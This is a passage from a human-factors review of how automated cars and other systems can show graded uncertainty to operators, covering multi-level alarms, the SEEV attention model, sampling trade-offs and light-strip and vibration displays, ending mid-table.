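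Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students had reduced the four levels to two, treating amber like red and yellow like green. If so, a two-state alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested that idea by adding a group with such an alarm, and it beat the other three systems. It went off for about 34 containers instead of 68, and 69 per cent of those 34 were faulty. Everybody in this group followed it so consistently that they all made the same number of mistakes. The alarm failed to detect more faults than any of the others, but this group still missed the fewest because nobody ignored it when it went off. In the four-level group, 10 of 14 people ignored most yellow warnings, and half repaired nearly all the amber containers. The three groups that also appear in the 2014 experiment total 44 people in both papers,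 so the later paper may add a group to the earlier data rather than repeat the experiment. The later analysis used a different statistical test, and in it the three-level system was no longer significantly better than the original two-state alarm.

This is good evidence that the position of the threshold can matter more than the number of levels, but the result depends on the equal penalties. If the penalty for missing a fault were ten times that for a needless repair, repairing would be the better choice whenever the chance of a fault was above about 9 per cent. Even the yellow containers would then be worth repairing, and it would be dangerous to ignore them as the students tended to do. For a driver, missing a failure is far worse than glancing at the road needlessly. The Berlin experiments did not vary the penalties, so it is unclear whether people would start to heed the lower levels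 when they should. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that many designers would accept an alarm that overlooks faults by design, because the designers could be held responsible for the consequences, and they see four levels as a compromise.

Showing more than four levels of uncertainty seems to help little. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels in an experiment with 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five were no better than four. An older experiment by Shurtleff, in which people identified shapes as friend or foe, found no difference between four, six and eight levels.

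Adding a third alert level did not make pilots faster or more accurate overall in either of two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Each experiment had 12 student pilots, who kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. The alert had either two levels or three, with a "maybe" in the middle. With three levels, the pilots' tracking error was about 7 per cent higher in the first experiment, and in the second they were less accurate at spotting conflicts when the tracking was hard.

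The counts in the paper may explain why. In the first experiment, 78 per cent of the two-level system's alerts pointed to a real conflict, as did 29 per cent of the cases with no alert. With three levels, the share of real conflicts was 81 per cent at the top level, 48 per cent in the middle and 28 per cent with no alert. The extra level barely changed the reliability of the top alert or of no alert, and it gave a quarter of all aircraft a middle-level alert that was right only about half the time. The Berlin system split alarms that were right 43 per cent of the time into one group that was right 88 per cent of the time and another that was right 29 per cent of the time, a difference people could act on. An extra level has to separate cases that differ in how likely the problem is to be real, and a designer can check this in the system's records before showing the display to anyone.

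Levels can also save attention when people have more than one way to respond. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey with the same simulated plant, half of the 60 participants could open a picture of a container and count marks on it before deciding. Among these participants, those with a two-state alarm opened the picture for 92 per cent of alarms, while those with three levels opened it for 92 per cent of amber warnings but only 37 per cent of red alarms, and responded to the rest with an immediate repair. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with three levels completed more orders.

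A driver can glance up, put down her book or take over, so her choices are closer to this version of the task than to the one with a single button. Someone reading AI advice labelled high, medium or low confidence can similarly accept it, check it or discard it. Graded levels are therefore more likely to be useful in these settings than the simplest alarm experiments suggest.

### Forms that people put in the same order

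Showing several levels of uncertainty is useful only if people can immediately tell which of two levels is higher. Mapmakers have long studied this question for visual variables, the basic properties of a mark that a designer can change, such as its size, colour or sharpness.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, tested 11 of these variables on 46 people. They drew coloured overlays on a picture of the road, as a car might project them onto its windscreen. One group saw overlays for steering and the other for braking and accelerating. For each variable, participants put three shuffled versions in order of urgency. The researchers had first asked about uncertainty and reliability, but people in the pilot studies struggled with those concepts.

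Each person's order was scored by how many of its three pairs ran in a given direction. The reported figure is the average for whichever direction scored higher, so 1 means everybody agreed and 0.5 means people were evenly split over which end was more urgent. Hue, which ran from blue through purple to red, scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. Flashing rate scored 0.90 for both, and saturation and transparency did about as well. Moving overlays scored 0.91 for steering but only 0.71 for speed. The lowest scores were 0.52 for the coarseness of a pattern, when it showed speed, and 0.57 for the position of the overlay, when it showed steering. A display that relied on either would mislead many drivers about whether the danger was rising or falling.

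Participants also rated hue the most suitable variable, giving it 83 points out of 100 for steering and 79 for speed. Transparency, flashing and saturation came next, with between 58 and 68 points. Participants tended to prefer the variables they had sorted quickly.

For size, lightness, saturation and sharpness, most participants chose the opposite order to that found in earlier research on maps. A blurred edge on a map suggests that the data are doubtful and deserve less weight, but higher uncertainty in a car means that the driver should pay more attention, so a fainter or blurrier mark gives the wrong signal. Designers therefore cannot assume that conventions from maps or weather charts will work in a car.

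A driver has to recognise a level that appears alone, which is harder than sorting pictures side by side. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018) tested something closer to the driver's task in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*. They seated 25 people in a driving simulator with a 50-centimetre light strip on top of the centre console. Participants saw four levels of each variable in order and then one at a time in random order, while keeping their eyes on a tablet. For every level they saw, they rated from 0 to 10 how well it matched each of the original four. The margin in the table is the average rating for the correct level minus that for the closest wrong one, at the level where this difference was smallest. The other two columns are ratings on a seven-point scale.

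| What changed | Smallest margin | Seemed logical | Felt interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.60 | 5.32 | 2.24 |
| Pulse rate | 0.60 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| Length of the light | 0.32 | 5.04 | 3.00 |
| Speed of movement | two of four levels confused | 5.04 | 3.52 |
| Brightness | 0.04 | 4.32 | 2.92 |
| Position | 3.15 | 3.52 | 2.84 |

Kunze and colleagues conclude that people could distinguish four levels of every variable except movement. This overstates the result for brightness, where people could hardly tell two of the levels apart (a margin of 0.04 on a ten-point scale). The margins for hue and pulse rate are also small. Position was by far the easiest to read, but participants saw no reason why a light further along the strip should mean more uncertainty. Of the six variables, hue offers the best compromise, since people found it the most logical and the least interrupting. Pulse rate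 interrupts most, which might suit the highest level of uncertainty.

These comparisons hold only for the steps the researchers chose. A wider range of brightness might have done better, and a scale from green to red might have given different results from one from blue to red. The researchers avoided traffic-light colours on the strip because many people cannot tell red from green. Colour associations may differ between cultures, but neither study examined this.

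### A separate level for each function

A display can also add detail by showing the uncertainty of each function, such as steering or braking, separately. This might keep people's distrust of one function from spreading to the others, as it did with the gauges in Keller and Rice's study.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*. Whether it improved takeovers depended on the driver's experience, and less experienced drivers gained most. Experienced drivers may already be able to see from the road which part of the driving is about to become difficult. In interviews, participants indicated that the added workload was a major obstacle to any benefit.

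Two functions with four levels each make 16 combinations, and the driver has to work out what each one means for her. Kunze names this workload as the main thing to consider before adding such detail to a display, and developed the windscreen overlays to reduce it. The overlays mark each function's uncertainty on the relevant part of the scene, so the driver does not have to match dashboard symbols to the road.

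The checking calculation implies that separate levels are worth this effort only if the driver would respond differently to each. She might watch the lane markings when the steering is uncertain and the car ahead when the braking is uncertain. But if a takeover request always gives her control of the whole car, she needs to be ready to take over every function, whichever one is failing. Kunze and colleagues suggest studying partial takeovers, in which the driver would, for example, steer while the car continued to control its speed. Separate levels would be easier to justify in such a car. Similarly, marking a single doubtful word or step in an AI answer makes most sense when the user can correct that part and keep the rest.

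## Why a separate display costs attention

Even a well-chosen display level helps a driver only if she reads it. If the number on a dashboard goes from 50 to 80 without a sound or a flash, a driver looking at a tablet won't know. She has to keep checking, because her last reading may be out of date as soon as she looks away, and most checks will show the same number as before. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, write that when a dashboard display needs regular glances, drivers may miss changes and the checking disrupts what they are doing.

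A driver who watched the display all the time would have no time for the side task, and Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. So she checks the display from time to time and assumes between checks that nothing has changed.

### Choosing to look and being made to look

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of attention. Goal-directed attention follows a person's own plans and knowledge, as when a driver who is reading decides to check the dashboard at the end of every page. Stimulus-driven attention is a response to something conspicuous, such as a bang or a flash, regardless of the person's plans. According to Kunze and colleagues, trust works through goal-directed attention, so it cannot direct a driver's eyes to a change she does not yet know about.

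In the heartbeat-in-the-fog experiment, drivers had to choose to read the number, while a red flash was meant to catch their eyes when the uncertainty level rose. A driver who missed a rise would keep solving puzzles when she should have been watching the road. Nothing flashed when the level fell, so she had to keep checking the number to know when she could return to her puzzles. If she missed a fall, she would watch the road for longer than necessary, which is safe but wastes the time that conditional automation gives her.

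People can miss even a flash, and Kunze and colleagues describe two reasons in their light-strip study. People often do not see a change that happens during a blink or an eye movement (change blindness). They can also overlook something obvious in plain view because their attention is on something else (inattentional blindness), as a driver searching for a blue letter among distractors may well do. Pilots have the same problem, although they train to scan their instruments. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) attribute many aircraft accidents partly to crews' failure to notice inconspicuous, unexpected events outside the centre of their vision.

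More drivers would notice a louder or brighter signal, but it would also interrupt them at every small change, and they might learn to ignore it. The designer of a graded display therefore has to decide which changes should interrupt the driver and which the driver can discover by looking at the display.

### What attracts the eyes

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict how people divide their gaze between several things they could look at. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, the four properties that, according to Wickens (2015), determine how attractive an area is to the eyes. In its simplest form, the model adds three of them and subtracts the fourth:

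$$\text{attractiveness} = \text{salience} - \text{effort} + \text{expectancy} + \text{value}$$

Each term has a weight, and the more attractive an area is compared with the others, the more often people look at it. In the fog experiment, the main areas the driver could look at were the road, the tablet and the heartbeat.

**Salience**, the stimulus-driven part of the model, is how conspicuous an area is. A tablet that shows a new puzzle every two seconds is much more conspicuous than motorway traffic in fog. The heartbeat pulsed constantly, so it may have attracted glances even when the level had not changed.

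**Effort** is what it takes to move the eyes to an area from where they are. The tablet was on the centre console, so a driver had to look up to the dashboard, read the number and then find her place in the puzzle again. Someone already looking at the road can check the same display with less effort, so it is hardest to check for the driver looking at the tablet, who needs it most.

**Expectancy** is how likely a look is to reveal something new, which depends mainly on how fast the source changes. The idea goes back to experiments by John Senders in the 1950s and 1960s. In work he published in 1983, five people watched six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds, and the number of glances at a dial rose linearly with the speed of its fluctuations. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the experiment with modern eye trackers. A later review,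 *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, concludes from those results that the original findings replicate.

Senders explained the pattern with the sampling theorem from communications engineering, under which reconstructing a signal requires at least two samples for every cycle of its fastest fluctuation. Catching a change in time to act on it takes more looks. If a car's uncertainty rises and falls no more than once in ten minutes, one look every five minutes would satisfy the theorem, but the driver could learn about the fog five minutes late, when the information was no longer useful.

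**Value** is how much the information matters to what the person is trying to do, and it explains why people look at things that hardly ever change. The road has little value to a driver who trusts the car and is solving puzzles. In this model, an uncertainty display works by raising the road's value when the car's automation is less reliable. The display also has its own value, which depends on whether a new reading would change what the driver does.

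Drivers looked at the heartbeat 12 per cent of the time in the thickest fog and about 5 per cent in clear air, although in that fog it was already at its maximum of 140 beats and could not rise. The model suggests two possible reasons. The faster pulse was more conspicuous, and drivers may have been watching for a fall, which would have let them go back to the puzzles. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

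Visible movement matters in display design because a display can lose it more easily than it loses its value. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), a further replication of Senders's work, used a window that followed each person's gaze and hid everything outside it. Without peripheral vision, people no longer divided their attention effectively between the dials. Some behaviour previously attributed to learned expectation was therefore probably a response to fast pointers seen in peripheral vision. The paper concludes that both salience and speed of change guide attention, and recommends making critical elements conspicuous. A dashboard number that changes only occasionally gives peripheral vision very little to detect.

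SEEV has few terms, but it has predicted pilots' attention well. In a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and where pilots looked, accounting for roughly 70 per cent of the variation. An extended version predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed critical cockpit events, with correlations above 0.95. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, propose using such models to narrow down the possible layouts of a workspace. But pilots have learned which instruments matter, so these results may not hold for a driver who is new to her car and watching an interesting film. Even if the model correctly predicted her average share of gaze, it would not show whether she was looking when the level changed.

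### The trade between gaze and delay

A small calculation shows what sampling a silent display involves. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose each glance at the display lasts g seconds and a new glance begins every T seconds. If changes come at random moments, one falls on average about halfway between two glances:

$$\text{share of gaze} = \frac{g}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{average delay} \approx \frac{T}{2}$$

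With glances of 0.8 seconds and the 12 per cent share from the thickest fog, T is about 6.7 seconds. A driver would then notice a change after about 3.3 seconds on average and 6.7 at worst. The average delay is nearly half the seven seconds between the takeover request and the crash in the same experiment.

The 0.8 seconds is an assumption, but the fog experiment allows a rough check. In one of their statistical models, Kunze and colleagues found that each additional glance per second at the road, the instruments or the heartbeat was associated with 22.4 fewer puzzles a minute. That is 60 more glances a minute, or about 0.37 fewer puzzles per glance. Drivers without the display took about 2.1 seconds per puzzle, so each glance corresponds to about 0.8 seconds of lost work. The statistical uncertainty is large, and anything from 0.4 to 1.2 seconds would fit. Still, the estimate suggests that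 extra glances alone could explain why drivers with the display completed fewer puzzles in clear air. They made about seven extra glances in 40 seconds, which corresponds to 3.9 fewer puzzles a minute, and the actual gap was 4.1.

Multiplying the share of gaze by the average delay gives

$$\frac{g}{T} \times \frac{T}{2} = \frac{g}{2}$$

T has dropped out. For a given length of glance, the product is fixed, so a driver who halves the time she gives to the display doubles the time she takes to notice a change. With 0.8-second glances, her options look like this:

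| Time between glances | Share of gaze | Average delay | Chance of noticing within 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 27% | 1.5 s | 100% |
| 6.7 s | 12% | 3.3 s | 100% |
| 16 s | 5% | 8 s | 44% |
| 40 s | 2% | 20 s | 18% |

The 12 per cent row makes the heartbeat look more effective than it was. Drivers gave it that much attention only when the fog was thickest, after the level had already risen. How soon drivers notice the first rise depends on how often they were looking before it, and in clear air they gave the heartbeat about 5 per cent of their attention. Without the red flash, they would have taken eight seconds on average to find out that the car was no longer handling the conditions well.

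Real glances are also irregular, which lengthens the average delay because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. *On Senders's models* describes both periodic and random models of sampling. If glances were entirely random but just as frequent, the average delay would double. At 12 per cent, it would be 6.7 seconds, almost as long as the takeover warning.

The danger of such delays depends on how early the uncertainty rises. In the fog experiment, the display had been at its highest level for 40 seconds when the takeover request came, so a driver who noticed three or even eight seconds late still had plenty of time to look around. If a sensor fails two seconds before the request, however, a driver who glances at the display every 6.7 seconds has a 30 per cent chance of seeing the change before the request, and otherwise the display does not help her. A silent display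 therefore suits conditions that worsen gradually, while in a sudden failure the driver depends almost entirely on the takeover request.

Only a smaller g would reduce both the average delay and the share of the driver's gaze that the display takes up. If she could read the level in 0.4 seconds, she could keep 12 per cent of her gaze on the display and cut the average delay to 1.7 seconds, or keep the 3.3-second delay with only 6 per cent of her gaze.

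### Putting the level where she needs it

One way to shorten the glance is to move the display closer to something she is already looking at. *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (Wickens and Carswell, 1995) gives the relevant design rule, which is that information with high task proximity should also have high display proximity. Pieces of information have task proximity if a person uses them for the same task or mental operation, and display proximity if she perceives them as close together. By the same principle, readings that she uses for separate purposes are better kept apart, so that one does not interfere with the other.

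Display proximity can depend on colour as well as distance. An earlier report, *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989), examined how spacing and colour affect people's judgements of whether an aircraft is about to stall. This judgement requires combining several readings, and a shared colour can mark them as belonging together even when they are on different dials.

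To apply the principle to an uncertainty display, the designer must first work out what the driver uses the level for. While she is solving puzzles, the level helps her decide whether to carry on or look up, so it belongs on the tablet, where she could read it almost without interrupting herself. Once she has looked up, it helps her interpret the scene, for instance by making her doubt that the car has seen the lorry ahead. For that use it belongs near the lorry, and the dashboard is not close to either place.

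No single place can serve both uses. A level shown on the tablet keeps her eyes there, so she may know exactly how unsure the car is without knowing anything about the traffic, and a carmaker can't show a level in a paper book. A mark on the windscreen suits a driver who is already watching the road, but one who is reading will not see it, and it can clutter the view or hide something behind it. Text is easier, because a mark on a doubtful sentence can appear where the reader is already looking.

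### Why the best sampler still misses failures

Drivers would miss changes even if they divided their attention perfectly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, made this argument in 2000 against blaming missed failures on complacency. If the best strategy is to check a reliable system only rarely, missing a failure is no evidence that a driver was careless.

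The sampling calculation can be extended to show this. Suppose each glance costs c, an important change comes once every N seconds on average, and each second of delay in noticing it costs h. Glancing every T seconds costs c/T per second in glances and hT/2N in delays. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2cN}{h}}$$

Suppose, again for illustration, that each glance takes 0.8 seconds from the driver's work, and that each second of delay in noticing a change is as bad as losing five seconds of work. If an important change comes every ten minutes, the best interval between glances is about 14 seconds, and she notices half of the changes within seven seconds. If the car becomes a hundred times more reliable, so that a change comes once in about 17 hours of driving, the best interval is about 139 seconds, and she notices one change in twenty within seven seconds. She has made no mistake,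 and her total loss from glances and delays is a tenth of what it was, but anyone who investigated one of the other nineteen changes would find that she was not looking when it happened.

To show complacency, an investigator therefore has to compare how often an operator looked with how often she should have looked, not just count the failures she missed. Moray and Inagaki, quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, write that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

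People also look less often than they should. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they ordinarily do for a driver with a side task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared people's monitoring with an optimal strategy in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less well than that strategy allowed.

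This contradicts the formula above, in which the best interval grows with reliability. The answer evidently depends on how a model weights glances and missed failures. But Moray and Inagaki's argument doesn't require the interval to grow. It requires only that the best strategy leave gaps between glances, as any strategy will if the person has something else to look at. The flight study does undermine the more reassuring conclusion that people miss failures only because they are sampling sensibly.

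The same argument applies to an uncertainty display, because it is one more thing to check. If the level hardly ever rises, a sensible driver will hardly ever look at it. But the display can give her a sign that stays visible for longer than the danger does. In 90-metre visibility at 70 mph, a stopped vehicle is in view for about three seconds before the car reaches it. A driver who looks up every 14 seconds has roughly a one-in-five chance of looking during that time, but she would notice a level that had been showing for 40 seconds if she looked at the dashboard and read it. For a shorter warning, she needs a signal that does not depend on her looking. Kunze and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Moray and Inagaki's work, but add that such signals must not become so frequent that people ignore them.

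### When a display frees more attention than it takes

A defender of the display could argue that it also saves attention. Without it, a driver who cannot tell how well the car is handling the conditions has to keep looking at the road to find out. A display that shows low uncertainty spares her those looks, and since uncertainty is low most of the time, the display could easily save at least as many glances as it requires.

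Whether it does depends mostly on how much she would have watched the road anyway. Consider 100 minutes of automated driving, 90 in clear air and 10 in thick fog. Suppose that a driver with a display behaves roughly as people did in the fog experiment. In clear air, she spends 10 per cent of the time looking at the road and 5 per cent looking at the display. In fog, she spends 35 per cent on the road and 12 per cent on the display. Over the whole trip, the two together take

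$$90 \times 0.15 + 10 \times 0.47 = 18.2 \text{ minutes}$$

Over 100 minutes, a display frees nearly 12 minutes for a wary driver who would otherwise watch the road 30 per cent of the time. It takes up about 8 extra minutes for an unworried driver who would otherwise watch the road 10 per cent of the time. The display breaks even for a driver who would otherwise watch the road about 18 per cent of the time.

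Losing 8 minutes is not necessarily bad for the unworried driver, because she spends about 2.5 of them looking at the road in fog, which is what the display is meant to make her do. But she spends 5.7 minutes looking at the display itself, 4.5 of them in clear air, when there is nothing to report.

The people in the fog experiment were well below the break-even point. Even in the thickest fog, those without a display looked at the road only about 12 per cent of the time, so a display could have freed little attention. In clear air, drivers with the heartbeat display still looked at the road for about five seconds out of 40, so the low reading did not make them look at it less.

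Helldin and colleagues' experiment supports the objection, since drivers who could see the bars looked away from the road more and still took over faster. This may be because driving through snow kept the drivers without the bars watching the road, so there was more attention for the bars to free. The seven bars may also have been quicker to read than a pulsing heartbeat with a number.

Even a wary driver benefits only if she believes a low reading. Operators of alarm systems that miss many faults go back to checking the raw data, and a driver who has once had trouble when the display showed 50 beats per minute could well do the same. She would then have to watch both the display and the road. She also has to be confident that she will notice when the reading rises. If she can find out only by looking, she will use some of the attention the display frees to check it.

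In the Berlin chemical-plant experiments, one group completed more orders with three alarm levels than with two. But each reading applied to a particular container that needed a decision, so participants did not have to keep checking whether an old reading still held.

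## Light strips, vibration and windscreen marks in place of a dashboard display

A car can convey its level of uncertainty without requiring the driver to glance at the dashboard. A light at the edge of her vision can change while she looks at a tablet, and her seat or belt can vibrate. The car can also display marks on the windscreen, which she sees when she looks at the road.

Kunze chose between these options by working out which senses a side task leaves free. Kunze cites an Erie Insurance survey of 2,932 American drivers, in which 45 per cent said they would talk on the phone while the car drove itself, 34 per cent said they would text, and 34 per cent said they would deal with email. Those activities take up hearing and central vision. Two tasks generally interfere less when they use different senses, so Kunze turned to peripheral vision and touch.

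Drivers can miss a light in plain view, and colour-blind drivers may misread its colour. A vibration is hard to miss, but one that lasted as long as the uncertainty would keep distracting the driver from her side task. Kunze therefore used light to show the current level of uncertainty and vibration only to signal a change.

### Why vibration works only as a warning

Kunze fitted a car seat with 12 small motors to find out what people take a vibration to mean. The 25 people who had rated the light strip also felt eight vibration patterns through this seat, three times each. They then rated from 1 to 7 how clearly each pattern showed that the car was struggling more than before, and how clearly it showed that the car was struggling less. Kunze avoided the word "uncertainty" because people in a pilot study had found it ambiguous.

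| Vibration | "Struggling more" | "Struggling less" |
|---|---|---|
| Grows stronger | 5.68 | 2.20 |
| Grows weaker | 4.88 | 3.04 |
| Moves up the seat | 5.08 | 2.64 |
| Moves down the seat | 4.64 | 3.24 |
| In the backrest | 4.80 | 2.64 |
| Under the thighs | 4.64 | 3.28 |
| 3-second pulses, short gaps | 5.36 | 2.20 |
| 1-second pulses, long gaps | 4.08 | 3.32 |

People took both upward and downward movements as signs of trouble, although Kunze had expected them to read an upward movement as rising uncertainty and a downward one as falling uncertainty. Even when a vibration faded away, they thought the car was struggling more. No pattern averaged above 3.32 for "struggling less" on a scale where 4 is neutral. People may have partly learned this association, since some carmakers already use seat vibration for collision alerts.

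Vibration, like the heartbeat's red flash, marks only rises in uncertainty. It can therefore alert a driver to look up, but in Kunze's design the light has to show her when uncertainty has fallen and she may go back to her book.

### What an unlit strip means

The light strip sat just above the tablet, as in the earlier test of hue, brightness and other variables. It changed in distinct steps; Kunze cites an earlier study in which most participants struggled to tell apart the degrees of a light that faded gradually from green to red. As uncertainty rose, the strip changed from blue towards red and grew longer, so that a colour-blind driver could go by its length. It never flashed more than three times a second, because faster flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

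The first version had four lit levels, the lowest deliberately faint. Kunze sent a description and an animation to five experts with at least five years' experience of designing or researching interfaces. In four comments, they objected that the lowest level was unnecessary. One expert suggested leaving the strip dark when uncertainty was very low, so that the driver would have one less thing to monitor, and Kunze made that change. Another wanted vibration used only at the highest level.

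The final version still had four states, but in one of them the strip was dark. Up to half of the strip lit up at low to moderate uncertainty, and at least half at moderate to high uncertainty. At the highest level the light pulsed, and the seat vibrated with growing strength when the car reached that level.

A dark strip is restful, but it could also mean that the display is broken. Kunze added separate small lights to show that the display was working, and a weakening vibration to signal a fault. Judging by the seat test, many drivers would mistake that vibration for a rise in uncertainty, which is the safer way to misread it. The display never failed in the experiment that followed, so it is unknown whether drivers would notice a fault or understand the signal.

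### The strip and seat against the heartbeat

Kunze compared the new display with the dashboard heartbeat in the same simulator. Twenty-four drivers, aged 27 on average, used each display on a separate 20-minute trip, and half started with the new one. As in the fog experiment, they did the search puzzle, the displayed level followed the fog, and each trip ended with an emergency takeover. The order of the levels differed between the two trips.

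When uncertainty rose from its lowest level, drivers looked at the road after an average of 2.6 seconds with the light strip and 7.8 seconds with the heartbeat.

A rough calculation suggests that many drivers had not noticed the heartbeat change. At the lowest level they looked at the road 5.5 per cent of the time. If each look lasted 0.8 seconds, as the estimate from the fog experiment suggests, they looked up about every 14.5 seconds, and a driver who had noticed nothing would look up after about 7.3 seconds on average. If each look lasted longer, the looks would be further apart, which would mean that the heartbeat change did make drivers look up somewhat sooner. The same calculation for the strip gives about 9 seconds, but drivers took only 2.6, so the strip clearly made them look up sooner.

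The eye-tracking results cover 20 of the drivers. Kunze left out four people, two because their recordings failed and two more to keep the order of the displays balanced.

| Uncertainty | Road: strip / heartbeat | Tablet: strip / heartbeat | Display: strip / heartbeat | Puzzles a minute: strip / heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4.5% / 5.5% | 59.4% / 55.2% | 0.3% / 2.0% | 30.9 / 29.9 |
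| Low to moderate | 16.4% / 12.2% | 45.6% / 34.9% | 4.1% / 7.6% | 25.2 / 26.2 |
| Moderate to high | 35.9% / 26.4% | 21.1% / 22.7% | 2.6% / 8.2% | 21.1 / 20.9 |
| Very high | 45.1% / 31.8% | 4.3% / 8.1% | 1.1% / 7.6% | 8.6 / 10.8 |

At the highest level, drivers spent 1.1 per cent of the time looking at the strip and 7.6 per cent looking at the heartbeat. They looked at the road 45 per cent of the time with the strip and 32 per cent with the heartbeat. Both differences were statistically significant.

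Drivers' attention to the road rose by 13 percentage points, and only about half of this increase came from looking less at the display. They also looked at the tablet less. Kunze suggests that with the heartbeat display, some drivers had at first missed the change to the highest level and carried on with their puzzles. A peripheral display can thus take less time to read and help drivers notice changes sooner.

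Drivers also took over more safely with the strip and seat, with a minimum time-to-collision that averaged 3.50 seconds, compared with 2.50 seconds with the heartbeat. With 24 people in the study, the true benefit could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Drivers first touched the controls after 1.25 seconds with the strip and 1.99 seconds with the heartbeat, but this difference was not significant. They swerved about equally hard with both.

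Drivers found the strip and seat much less tiring to use than the heartbeat. On the seven-point workload scales, mental demand averaged 3.1 with the strip and 5.3 with the heartbeat, effort averaged 3.1 and 5.2, and frustration was also lower with the strip. Twenty of the 24 drivers preferred the strip and seat, three preferred the heartbeat, and one was undecided. One driver explained the extra glances at the heartbeat: "I wasn't confident that I would notice if a number on the display changed." Those who preferred the heartbeat mostly liked having driving information in its usual place. Some drivers also said that its position made them monitor the car more actively, but the gaze data show that drivers watched the road less when using it.

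Trust was similar with both displays. It fell from 88 per cent at the lowest uncertainty level to 29 per cent at the highest with the strip, and from 86 to 33 per cent with the heartbeat. Drivers evidently understood both displays, so the strip's advantage is probably that they could notice the level more easily.

### Why drivers did not solve more puzzles

Drivers solved about as many puzzles in the side task with the light strip as with the heartbeat display, although a display that needs fewer glances should leave more time for the puzzles. At the lowest level, where needing fewer glances matters most, they solved 30.9 a minute with the strip and 29.9 with the heartbeat, a difference that chance could easily explain.

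Drivers in this experiment looked at the heartbeat only 2 per cent of the time, so there was little time to save. In the fog experiment, the figure in clear air was about 5 per cent. Kunze suggests that drivers who made two trips grew more familiar with the car and ignored the heartbeat more. Cutting the time spent looking from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent frees about one second a minute. At the rate estimated from the fog experiment, that would let a driver solve about half a puzzle more, which is too small a gain for a study of this size to detect.

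At the next level, drivers with the strip looked at the tablet 46 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent with the heartbeat, yet solved slightly fewer puzzles. Kunze points out that the strip lit up for the first time at this level and may have distracted them. Gaps in the eye tracking probably also exaggerate the difference in tablet time. The shares for the road, tablet and display add up to 66 per cent with the strip but only 55 per cent with the heartbeat, so the tracker missed more with the heartbeat. Of the time the tracker assigned to these three areas, the tablet's share was 69 per cent with the strip and 64 per cent with the heartbeat.

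### Whether gaze changed step by step

Unlike the fog experiment, this one has gaze data for all four levels. With the strip, the share of gaze on the road rose by 12 percentage points at the first step between levels, 20 at the second and 9 at the third. With the heartbeat, it rose by 7, 14 and 5 points.

On average, drivers' gaze changed with each level on both displays. Drivers with the strip looked at the road eight times as much at the second-highest level as at the lowest, and even more at the highest.

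But Kunze tested only whether gaze differed between the two displays at the highest level, not whether it differed between neighbouring levels. The averages may also hide abrupt switches by individual drivers at different levels, as with trust in the fog experiment. Drivers with the strip differed most from each other at the second-highest level, where the standard deviation for looking at the road was 24 points, compared with 5 at the lowest level and 17 at the highest.

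And because the level followed the fog again, drivers may still have gone partly by the weather.

### What made the difference

The strip differed from the heartbeat in several ways at once. It used colour and length instead of a number, sat just above the tablet instead of on the dashboard, and came with a vibrating seat. Kunze acknowledges that a dashboard display with simpler signs would probably have done better. Moving the heartbeat to the top of the centre console might also have helped.

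The effects of light and vibration cannot be separated, because nobody drove with only one of them. The seat vibrated only at the highest level, but drivers with the strip also looked at the road more at both middle levels, so the light probably had some effect by itself. However, those differences are untested, and a driver who had already felt the seat vibrate may have stayed more alert for the rest of the trip.

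The strip-and-seat experiment had no group without a display. Its drivers had a minimum time-to-collision one second longer with the strip and seat than with the heartbeat. In the fog experiment, drivers with the heartbeat had a minimum 1.1 seconds longer than drivers with no display. The two gains can't reliably be added, because the experiments used different people and each driver in the strip-and-seat experiment went through two takeovers and could expect the second. The strip very likely beats having no display, but by how much is a guess.

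The laboratory also favoured the light strip, because the tablet was fixed directly below it and the lighting was constant. On the road, bright sun could wash out the light, and a driver who turns to a child in the back seat would not see it. She would still feel the seat vibrate, which is a good reason to keep the vibration even if the light turns out to produce most of the effect. Each driver spent only 20 minutes with each display, which is too short to find out whether people get used to a pulsing light and stop reacting.

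### A belt that points towards the danger

Vibration can also indicate the direction of a hazard and how soon a collision could happen. In *Feeling Uncertain*, Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020) tested a belt with 16 motors that vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from. The vibration began when a collision was nine seconds away and grew stronger as the time ran down.

When the car's sensors could not determine which lane the other vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth once a second across the part of the belt that covered both lanes. This vaguer direction showed uncertainty about one vehicle's position, not a general level of uncertainty.

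Fourteen people, 13 of them men, steered a simulated car themselves along a two-lane motorway at about 120 km/h. In thick fog they could see only 33 metres, or one second ahead. They drove through this fog with three versions of the belt:

| What the belt signalled beyond 33 metres | Minimum time-to-collision |
|---|---|
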